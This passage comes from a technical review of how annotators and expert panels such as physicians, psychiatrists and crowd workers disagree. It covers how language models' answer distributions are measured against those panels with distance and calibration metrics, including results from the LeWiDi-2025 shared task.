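Across the dataset, annotators withdrew all support from 129 of 878 labels, or about 15% (counting each label once per item, however many people gave it). After annotators checked their own answers, the average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, and Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. When only answers approved by their peers were kept, the average was 1.28 and alpha was 0.69. Some of the rise in alpha is automatic, since deleting rejected answers usually leaves answers that are more alike. Still, the second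 round removed a fair amount of error and left a lot of disagreement.

Rare answers were more likely than others to be errors, but most were not. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers had chosen them. Of the 100 least-chosen labels, 35 were errors by the annotators' own later judgment, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. Ranking by how often the three peers had approved the explanations put 47 errors in the bottom 100, so a few colleagues who read the reasons are a better guide to error than a large vote count. The lone dissenter's answer in the 24–1 vote therefore deserves a second look more than most answers do, but an evaluator who deleted all such answers would discard many that the dissenters would defend.

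How much of the disagreement looks like error also depends on how error is defined. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalyses the VariErr data with two definitions. If an error is a departure from the consensus, errors vary more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in the statistical model), and the odds of an error are about nine times higher on ambiguous items. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the measure of ambiguity comes from the annotations themselves. If an error is an answer that its own author later rejects, errors vary mostly between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05). The odds of an error are then about a third lower on ambiguous items, because annotators tended to stand by their answers to these items even though colleagues had answered differently.

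*From Ground Truth to Measurement* concludes that the disagreement in VariErr comes more from stable differences between annotators than from difficult items. This seems a little too strong. VariErr had only four annotators, and the large difference between them under the second definition means that some withdrew their own answers much more readily than others, which is not the same as holding different views. Certain pairs also tended to accept each other's answers. As the paper acknowledges, such pairs may share a legitimate perspective, but they may instead share a shortcut or have learned from the same training examples.

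A changed answer is even harder to interpret when the question is about values. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants decided over ten sessions which of two patients should receive a kidney. Models fitted to answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions, so participants may have been changing how they decided, in addition to any occasional slips. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about similar choices. Two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count when asked for their reasons, and others wanted more information before settling on an answer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies the same problem by repeating kidney scenarios over five sessions and then asking participants how they made their decisions.

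These participants were not deciding as transplant specialists, and experts may change their answers less often. But the same problem would arise with doctors, because the correction by Gordon and colleagues, described earlier, counts every changed answer as a slip. If some answers change because people thought harder, the correction removes sincere uncertainty along with carelessness. Asking for reasons both times would help distinguish the two, though the request itself may prompt people to change their minds.

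### Physicians grading AI answers

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed a much larger set of expert judgments from HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating medical AI. In each of the 60,896 judgments, one of 186 physicians marked whether an AI model's response in a conversation met one of 34 criteria. The judgments covered 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

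Borgohain and Mariathas treated each judgment as a sum of parts:

$$y = \mu + d + c + e$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the physician marks the criterion as met and 0 if not, $\mu$ is the overall average, $d$ is the physician's general leniency, $c$ is how readily responses meet that criterion, and $e$ is whatever remains. They estimated how much each part contributes to the variance of the judgments.

| Component | Share of variance | What it captures |
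|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians mark more criteria as met than others do |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Responses meet some criteria more often than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as a mixture of two kinds of noise, using terms from Kahneman and colleagues. Pattern noise is a physician's particular reaction to a particular case, and occasion noise is variation in the same physician's judgment from day to day. But the model has no term for the case, so if every physician agrees that one response is good and another is bad, the difference between the two responses also ends up in the residual. The residual could therefore be large even if physicians never disagreed.

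On an average case, about 22% of pairs of physicians disagree, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. With yes-or-no answers, the variance between physicians on the same case is half of that, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. These figures suggest that most of the residual, around 60% of the variance, is disagreement between physicians who judged the same case. The remaining 40% or so lies between cases or criteria that the physicians judged alike.

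We don't know how much of that 60% is error, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined borderline breast biopsies and agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. From this, they suggest that occasion noise might make up 20–40% of the residual. That estimate is a guess based on a different task, and they treat it as a reason to run the repeat test.

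Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few eccentric graders do not account for the disagreement. The wording of the criteria also explains little. Physicians disagreed more over criteria with more normative language, but a model that included normative language and the lengths of the criterion and the response explained only about 1% of the variation in whether they disagreed.

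The clearest result is that disagreement was about twice as common when uncertainty was reducible as when it was irreducible or absent. Physicians had sorted some of the conversations into these three groups in a separate process. The rate of disagreement was 28.0% for conversations with reducible uncertainty, which lacked some context or contained an ambiguous phrase. It was 13.4% for those with only irreducible uncertainty, which involved real medical ambiguity, and 13.2% for those with no uncertainty.

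Borgohain and Mariathas compare the groups with odds ratios. For reducible uncertainty, the disagreement rates of 28.0% and 13.2% correspond to odds of 0.39 to 1 and 0.15 to 1, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.55. For irreducible uncertainty, the ratio is 1.01, which means there is almost no difference between the groups.

The 2.55 figure supports the idea that incomplete questions cause disagreement that an evaluator could avoid. But the tags account for only about 3% of the variation, so filling every gap would probably leave most of the disagreement. Part of the difference may also come from the criteria, because conversations with missing information may involve more cases that test whether a model sought more context. Physicians disagreed on 30% of those cases, compared with 19% of cases about hedging.

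The null result for medical ambiguity is compatible with a small effect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 1.25, which corresponds to disagreement rates of about 11% to 16%. This range excludes an effect close in size to that of missing information.

A bigger limitation is that the physicians graded responses against a criterion and did not have to choose a treatment. Two doctors who would make opposite decisions in an uncertain case can easily agree that a response explained the uncertainty well. Medical ambiguity is also largely about facts, such as whether a treatment will work, and the tags don't identify conflicts between values, such as liberty and safety. So the result is good evidence that medical ambiguity does not make these responses much harder to grade, but very weak evidence about whether value conflicts divide doctors when they treat patients.

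### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

A smaller study appears to have found the opposite. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts from imaginary users with mental health problems and collected 360 responses from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm. They used the same written rubric and, before starting, spent 90 minutes together practising and discussing their differences.

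Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening, and values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which indicates less agreement than expected by chance.

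The psychiatrists disagreed particularly strongly about some of the most dangerous material. Their scores were on average 0.598 points from the mean for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues single out suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topics, although scores varied slightly more for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, at 0.602. The gap of 0.14 points between suicide and ADHD is modest on a five-point scale, but agreement is most desirable where a bad answer could lead to someone's death.

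In interviews after the scoring, the three described different priorities:

- Psychiatrist A started by asking whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly forgiving if it could not. A's scores were the highest, with a mean of 4.19.
- Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. A safe but cold response could fail if it made someone close the chat. B's mean was 3.76.
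- Psychiatrist C emphasised cultural context and how little a model knows about its user. C's mean was 3.64.

The sharpest conflict was over boundaries. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A had given a 4. C explained that a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A required only that the response not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better measurement could not resolve it.

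The interviews make this plausible, but the rubric gives some reason for doubt. It defines a 2 for boundaries as both having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role. A response that has no disclaimer but sensibly refers the user to a doctor fits neither description. C may have taken the wording on disclaimers literally, while A went by the wording on overstepping. If so, some of the most striking disagreement in the study comes from ambiguous wording, and scoring disclaimers and overstepping separately would reduce it. C also had a substantive reason for wanting the reminder, so both explanations could be partly right.

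The negative alpha mostly reflects a difference in standards, though Jafari and colleagues take it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. A psychiatrist who gives almost everything a 2 will rarely match one whose scores run from 3 to 5, even if they don't rank the responses in opposite orders.

Another part of the argument seems to rest on a misreading of the harm scales. C gave the highest scores on both harm factors, 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, and Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the most harm. But on the printed scales, 5 means no foreseeable harm and 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. So C apparently found the responses the least harmful of the three, while judging them the least adequate on boundaries and empathy. That position is coherent, but it doesn't fit the paper's description of C as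 uniformly severe.

More generally, the explanations experts give afterwards can be a poor guide to their judgments. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The experts later filled in a questionnaire about their backgrounds and criteria. The researchers then modified a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert's scores. Adding the expert's stated criteria to the background information made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one.

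The experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words, or they may have rationalised their scores after the fact. A more capable model might also have made better use of the criteria. Whatever the reason, experts' accounts of how they made their judgments can be unreliable, including the psychiatrists' accounts. VariErr has an advantage here because its annotators wrote their explanations while choosing their labels.

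Lin and colleagues also had experts score some proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The published percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so the number of repeated scores may have been very small. The model matched experts' exact scores about a third of the time on technical validity, market size and specificity, but less than 10% of the time on competitive advantage, need and innovativeness, which depend more on outside knowledge or on values. This fits the idea that value-laden judgments are harder to predict, but it doesn't show that the experts made more mistakes on them.

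### Small differences or coherent outlooks?

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explains only 2.4% of the variance, while Jafari and colleagues found psychiatrists with stable and incompatible outlooks. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two intraclass correlations measure different things. The first is the share of variance that comes from the physician, so a low value means that physicians are about equally lenient. The psychiatrists' 0.087 is the share that comes from the response, so a low value means that they agree very little. The same group of doctors could easily have low values on both.

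The rest of the conflict comes largely from averaging. A's mean score over all eight factors was 0.55 points higher than C's, but A scored 1.69 points higher on boundaries and 0.45 points lower on likelihood of harm. A single leniency score for each psychiatrist would miss most of this because the differences partly cancel, and the HealthBench model gives each physician only one such score. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician treats each criterion, it accounted for about half of the variance previously attributed to the criteria, or roughly 8% of the total. So the HealthBench physicians also differ in the stable ways that the psychiatrists did, and these differences are about three times as large as the 2.4% figure, though still small next to the residual.

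The tasks probably matter as well. HealthBench physicians gave a yes or no on a specific criterion, whereas the psychiatrists rated broad qualities such as empathy on a five-point scale, which leaves more room for personal standards. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that the looser task would produce more disagreement.

Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose three psychiatrists with different specialties and orientations, so their study shows that such outlooks can exist among qualified psychiatrists, but not how common they are. One strict scorer can also dominate a panel of three. Without psychiatrist C, the largest gap on boundaries would be 0.28 points instead of 1.69. HealthBench had many physicians, but 94% of its cases had only two graders, and nobody interviewed them about their reasons.

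Neither study can estimate how much of the disagreement is error, because no one in either study judged the same item twice. The most direct estimate available here comes from VariErr, in which annotators withdrew 15% of labels, but that was a language task. To estimate error in a panel on medical dilemmas, an evaluator would have to repeat some cases, record the doctors' reasons at the time, and ask what information they had assumed.

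The evaluator should also examine each doctor's choices separately for each value. A doctor who consistently puts patients' wishes first would discharge the psychiatric patient, but might well agree to a risky operation that a competent patient insisted on. That doctor's average willingness to intervene across the two cases would look ordinary.

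## How is a model compared with a distribution of human answers?

Suppose the doctors have checked their answers and still split 14–11 over the psychiatric patient. To compare a model with that 56–44 split, an evaluator needs a pair of percentages for the model and a formula for the distance between the two pairs. The result can change a good deal depending on how the evaluator gets the model's percentages and which formula they use.

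### Getting percentages from a model

The most direct method is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. This measures what people who ask the model would actually get, but it takes many queries, and evaluators often limit the number. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used five samples per question, and *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used ten where token probabilities were unavailable. With five samples, a model that truly matched the doctors' split would appear to be 18 percentage points away on average, purely by chance. With 100 samples, the figure would be about 4 points.

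Token probabilities avoid this problem. A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and before writing each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the choices are A (hold) and B (discharge), the evaluator can take the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to one. Some companies don't reveal these numbers, or reveal only the largest. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) had access to the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and used repeated sampling for GPT-5.

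The evaluator can also ask the model to state the percentages, for example what share of emergency doctors would hold this patient. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares this method with using token probabilities and with having the model write a sequence of 30 simulated answers in one response.

Sampling and token probabilities should agree if the model answers immediately with a single letter and the evaluator samples at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random the output is. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so a 56–44 split becomes 62–38 at a temperature of 0.5, and at 0 the model always answers "hold". The two methods can also differ when a model reasons before answering, because the probability of each letter depends on the reasoning the model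 has just written.

The percentages a model states can be very different from both. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answers. Asked to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70–30.

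The same thing happened with real opinions. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from American surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, described by traits such as age, race and party. The pooled answers were 46 percentage points from the survey results on average, compared with 22 points when GPT-4o was asked for the percentages in a single request. The pooled answers were no closer when the descriptions came from people who had taken the survey.

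Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the later stages of training, which turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. In OLMo-2, a model family whose training process is fully published, the average distance from a requested distribution rose at every stage, from 0.24 before this training to 0.44 at the end. They suggest that when training rewards single answers, a model's optimal strategy is to repeat its best one. Models trained on data about human behaviour may be different. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer to people when they stated the distribution than when their answers were sampled, but Centaur-70B, which was trained on such data, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones.

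So the evaluator has to decide what the comparison is for. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) calls a model's token probabilities its behaviour and its stated percentages its knowledge. When three models were asked to predict the opinions of particular countries, the most likely answer differed between the two measures on 37% of questions. A model could state that 56% of doctors would hold the patient and still recommend the hold every time. This is coherent, since a doctor may know that colleagues are divided and still have a firm view. But the model's stated percentages would put it 0 points from the panel, while its token probabilities would put it 44 points away.

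For advice to patients, the model's behaviour matters, whereas its stated percentages show only whether it knows how doctors divide. A good score on stated percentages can also be partly luck. Liu and colleagues found that one model's stated percentages matched Mongolians' answers more closely than those of all but one of 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, and the model's stated percentages also tended to be flat.

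Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions, with weights that mostly preserve the model's top answer. The mixture may help researchers simulate survey respondents, but it is less useful for evaluating advice because it describes neither the model's recommendation nor its prediction of doctors' answers.

Jang and colleagues also tried shuffling the order of the options and rephrasing the question between calls. This cut the average distance from 46 points to 36, and the extra variation partly followed real differences between Democrats and Republicans. An evaluator should vary the wording anyway, but also check why the answers change. If a model says "hold" whenever that option comes first, and the order is random, its answers will split about 50–50. That would be close to the doctors' split, but it would result from the order of the options rather than from weighing safety against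 liberty.

### Measuring the distance

Write $p_k$ for the panel's share on option $k$ and $q_k$ for the model's. The simplest measure is the total variation distance:

$$\text{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. For a model that always recommends the hold, it is half the sum of 0.44 and 0.44, which is 0.44. The Manhattan distance is the full sum, 0.88.

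Distances calculated with and without the factor of one half are easy to confuse. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, report a "Manhattan" distance of 0.26 for a simple baseline on the training part of a dataset about irony. The organisers of the competition they entered report 0.518 for the same baseline on the test part. The most likely explanation is that only one of these figures includes the factor of one half.

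Cross-entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence come from information theory:

$$H(p,q)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 q_k, \qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence both penalise a model for giving low probability to answers that people choose. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) notes that they differ only by the entropy of the human distribution. They therefore rank models identically on a given set of cases, but only the Kullback–Leibler divergence is always 0 for a perfect match.

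If the model never answers "discharge", both are infinite, because 11 doctors chose an option that the model gives zero probability. The reverse divergence, $D(q\,\|\,p)$, is only 0.84, because a fair number of doctors chose the model's only answer. A model that would recommend discharge once in a thousand runs has a true divergence of 3.4, but a test of 100 runs would usually miss that answer and give an infinite estimate. Evaluators can prevent this by adding a small probability to every option, but the score then depends on how much they add. If they gave "discharge" a probability of 1%, the score would be 1.9.

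The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing both distributions with their average, $m$:

$$\text{JS}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}D(p\,\|\,m)+\frac{1}{2}D(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m=\frac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

Here $m$ is 78% hold and 22% discharge. The panel's divergence from $m$ is 0.17 and the model's is 0.36, so their average is about 0.27. With logarithms in base 2, the measure always lies between 0 and 1, and it doesn't matter which distribution comes first.

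The table compares five possible models with the 14–11 panel.

| Model's answers (hold–discharge) | Total variation | Manhattan | Cross-entropy | Kullback–Leibler, $D(p\,\Vert\,q)$ | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56–44 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 44–56 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 1.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 95–5 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.94 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 100–0 | 0.44 | 0.88 | infinite | infinite | 0.27 | 0.52 |
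| 0–100 | 0.56 | 1.12 | infinite | infinite | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The 44–56 model favours the option that most doctors reject, but on every measure it is closer to the panel than the model that always sides with the majority. A test against the gold label would reverse that ranking. Harju and Mesaros (2023), in *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall*, give a similar example for systems that detect sounds. When they rounded shares near one half up or down, the predictions closest to the human labels scored 0 out of 100, while a slightly worse set scored 100.

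The last two columns contain the same measure before and after taking a square root. Some papers report the divergence and others the root, which is the Jensen–Shannon distance, and both often go by the abbreviation JSD. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) it stands for the divergence, and in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) for the distance. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, print the formula for the divergence and also call it a distance. Someone who read 0.27 in one paper and 0.52 in another could think that the second model was nearly twice as far from people, when both numbers describe the same answers. Squaring a distance recovers the divergence for a single case, but not for an average over many cases. (The figures for ChaosNLI given earlier are distances.)

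### Answers on a scale

None of these measures accounts for the order of the options. Suppose the 25 doctors instead rate how appropriate a hold would be from 1 to 5, with 14 choosing 4 and 11 choosing 5. One model always answers 3 and another always answers 1. No doctor gave either answer, so both models have a total variation distance of 1, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 1 and an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence, even though the first model is much closer to the doctors' ratings.

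The Wasserstein distance captures this. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps. For $K$ ordered options one step apart, it is

$$W(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|P_k-Q_k|$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of answers at or below option $k$. For the model that always answers 3, 56% of the answers have to move one step and 44% have to move two, which gives 1.44. For the model that always answers 1, the distance is 3.44. Liu and colleagues divide by the largest possible distance, here 4, and subtract the result from 1, so the two models would have alignment scores of 0.64 and 0.14.

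The measure assumes that all steps are the same size, which is doubtful for ratings. It can also give a better score to a compromise that nobody chose. If 14 doctors chose 1 and 11 chose 5, a model that always answered 3 would be 2.0 from the panel, while one that always answered 5 would be 2.24 away. Total variation gives the opposite ranking, because 11 doctors answered 5 and none answered 3. When a panel splits into two camps, reporting both measures is safer.

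With two options one step apart, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation, so it adds nothing to the hold-or-discharge question.

### Comparing many cases at once

Evaluators usually average these distances over all the cases in a test. They may also want to know whether the model is uncertain about the cases that divide people. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* measures this with an entropy correlation. The evaluator computes the entropy of the human answers and of the model's answers for every case, ranks the cases by each, and correlates the two rankings:

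$$\rho=\text{corr}\big(\text{rank}\,H(p_i),\ \text{rank}\,H(q_i)\big)$$

Here $i$ runs over the cases. A value of 1 means that the model's answers vary most on the cases that divide people most. Like entropy itself, the correlation doesn't depend on which option is ahead. It also doesn't depend on the overall amount of variation, so a model whose answers were never more evenly split than 95–5 could still score 1. If a model's answer never varies on any case, all its entropies are 0 and the correlation is undefined.

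Treating the model as one more rater and computing an agreement coefficient can mislead, as Elangovan and colleagues show. They compared Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, with the five people who had labelled each item in the MNLI collection. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the model's majority answer and theirs, so the model looked at least as good as a person. But on the 58% of items where all the people agreed, alpha was 1.00 among them and only 0.83 for the model. The model made up the difference on the most divided items, where alpha was 0.04 among the people and 0.37 for the model. A simulated rater that answered at random also looked better than people when they disagreed enough, because its agreement with them could not be much lower than their agreement with each other. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for cases with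 high and low agreement.

Elangovan and colleagues also offer a method for datasets with only a few answers per item. They group the items by their majority or median answer, pool all the answers within each group, and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between people and model for each pool. This gives steadier numbers but can hide large errors, as they acknowledge. Suppose doctors split 24–1 on one case and 14–11 on another in the same group. A model that split 56%–44% on the first and 96%–4% on the second would have a divergence of 0, because the mistakes cancel out when the answers are pooled.

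### Why ordinary calibration fails

Calibration is a common way to check whether a model's confidence is justified. If a model is 90% confident on each of 100 questions, it should get about 90 of them right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts a model's $N$ predictions into groups $B_m$ with similar confidence, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

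The formula requires a right answer for every question, and evaluators usually use the majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows why this is a problem when people are divided. If doctors split 14–11 in favour of the hold on every case in a test, a model that reproduces the split gives "hold" a probability of 56%. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100% and its calibration error is 0.44. A model that is certain of the hold every time has an error of 0. The model that shows no sign of the disagreement therefore gets the better score on ordinary calibration.

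Baan and colleagues confirmed this on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. A hypothetical classifier whose predictions exactly matched the distribution of the 100 human answers had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

They propose three measures that compare the model with people on each case:

- The entropy error is the model's entropy minus the panel's. For the model that always says "hold", it is −0.99, which means the model is far too decisive.
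- The ranking score is the share of cases where the model puts all the options in the same order of popularity as people do. The same model gets this case right.
- The distribution error is the total variation distance, here 0.44.

Temperature scaling, a popular way to improve calibration, looks less effective under the new measures. It adjusts the temperature described earlier to make a model's confidence fit its accuracy. It reduced RoBERTa's ordinary calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distribution error only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. There were fewer very bad cases, but also fewer cases where the model matched the human answers almost exactly.

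To find out what a good result would look like, Baan and colleagues twice drew 20 of the 100 human answers for each item and treated each set of draws as the predictions of a classifier. The two human classifiers had almost the same pattern of errors, and RoBERTa's errors were often much larger, with or without temperature scaling. This comparison slightly favors the human classifiers, because their 20 answers are among the 100 used to judge them, but that could not explain such a large gap.

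More recent work keeps the conclusion but uses other distances. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) rejects the expected calibration error for tasks on which people differ because it measures calibration only for the most likely answer. The paper's main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's.

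### The Learning with Disagreements competition

The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks apply these measures in a public competition. In the third edition, described by Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 15 teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets:

- The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus has about 7,000 short exchanges, each rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6 by at least four people.
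- MultiPICo has 18,778 pairs of posts and replies in nine languages. About five people, from a pool of 506, marked each reply as ironic or not.
- A new paraphrase dataset has 500 pairs of questions. The same four people rated every pair from −5 to 5 for how closely the questions matched in meaning.
- The last is VariErr NLI, described earlier. The competition used only the annotators' original answers, from before they checked them.

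In one task, teams predicted the distribution of answers to each item. In the other, they predicted what each annotator had answered.

Earlier editions scored predicted distributions by cross-entropy. The organisers dropped it after Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024) found, in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, that it can give "fairly paradoxical results". In the doctors' votes, a model that matches the 14–11 split exactly has a cross-entropy of 0.99, while a model that answers 80–20 on the 24–1 case scores 0.40, which looks much better even though it misses by 16 points. The 2025 competition used the Manhattan distance for irony and VariErr, and the Wasserstein distance for the two rating scales.

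A drawback of this change is that the Manhattan distance, unlike cross-entropy, can score a wrong prediction better than the true split when there are few annotators. Suppose doctors split 56–44 in favor of "hold", but only one of them answers each case. A model that always said "hold" would have an average total variation distance of 0.44 from that one answer, while a model that gave the true split would average 0.49. With five annotators the effect is small, but a model would still do slightly better by predicting 60–40 than by predicting the true split.

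For the task of predicting individuals, let $t_k$ be annotator $k$'s answer to an item and $\hat{t}_k$ the prediction, with $a$ annotators and a scale whose ends are $s$ points apart. The error on that item is

$$\frac{1}{a}\sum_{k=1}^{a}|t_k-\hat{t}_k| \quad\text{for yes-or-no answers,}\qquad \frac{1}{a}\sum_{k=1}^{a}\frac{|t_k-\hat{t}_k|}{s}\quad\text{for ratings}$$

The first measure is the share of annotators whose labels the system predicts incorrectly. For VariErr, the organisers treat each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question and average the results.

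Opt-ICL, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025), won both tasks overall. DeMeVa, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), came second, and twinhter came third among the teams. The table compares these systems with random guessing and with a baseline that always gives the most common answer or distribution from the training data. Lower scores are better.

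| Dataset and measure | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Most common | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, distribution (Wasserstein) | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Irony, distribution (Manhattan) | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Paraphrase, distribution (Wasserstein) | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| VariErr, distribution (Manhattan) | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |
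| Sarcasm, individuals (scaled distance) | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 | 0.352 |
| Irony, individuals (error rate) | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
| Paraphrase, individuals (scaled distance) | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| VariErr, individuals (error rate) | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.497 |

The Wasserstein scores for sarcasm and paraphrase aren't comparable with each other, because one scale is 5 points long and the other 10.

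Irony was the hardest to predict. The best system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, only slightly better than the 31.6% from always predicting the most common answer, and no other team beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of annotators was the reason. The improvements on paraphrase and VariErr were much larger, but those test sets had only 50 items each, all answered by the same four people.

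All three leading systems predicted each annotator's answers first and then combined those predictions into a distribution. An annotator's earlier answers were the best evidence for these predictions. Opt-ICL included as many of them in the model's instructions as would fit, about 29 per annotator for sarcasm. When Sorensen and Choi included only one, the error on individual sarcasm ratings rose from 0.156 to 0.185. Leaving out the annotator's age and gender made no difference. This suggests that, for a panel of doctors, a record of each doctor's past decisions would be more useful than a description of the doctor.

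Ruiz and colleagues asked a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, to state the distribution, without training it on the data. Averaging several of its answers reduced the distance on every dataset, for example from 1.00 to 0.91 on the training part of the sarcasm data. Having a second model pick the answer with the best reasoning steps, a method borrowed from mathematics, did not help consistently. Ignatev and colleagues noticed that their models often predicted unanimity on items that looked straightforward but had divided the annotators.

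Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether a system can predict the answers of a new annotator. It also measured only how well systems predict other people's answers, so a system could win both tasks and still recommend the hold to every patient.

### Single experts are also far from the panel

These distances have a more basic limit as a test of whether a model's advice is reasonable. Because each doctor gave only one answer, the 14 who chose the hold are each 0.44 from the panel and the 11 who chose discharge are each 0.56 away, an average of 0.49. The model that always recommends the hold is also 0.44 away, which is as close as the nearest doctors and closer than the average doctor. A program that ignored the patient's notes and chose the hold at random 56% of the time would score a perfect 0.

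A large distance is more informative when the doctors nearly agree. If all 25 chose the hold, each would be at a distance of 0, and a model that always recommended discharge would be at 1. On the 24–1 case, 24 doctors are at 0.04 and the dissenter is at 0.96, so only one doctor is as far away as a model at 0.96. A distance of 0.44 therefore means little unless it is compared with the range of the experts' own distances. The 56–44 split is also only an estimate from 25 people.

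## Do current models reproduce the human spread?

Current language models mostly do not reproduce the human spread. When people nearly agree on a value question, models usually give the popular answer too, but when people are divided, most models still give one answer almost every time. Four recent studies directly compare people's answers with models' answers. Three used members of the public, and the fourth used experts who were interpreting interviews rather than deciding what someone ought to do, so these studies provide little direct evidence about panels of doctors.

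### Where people agree and where they divide

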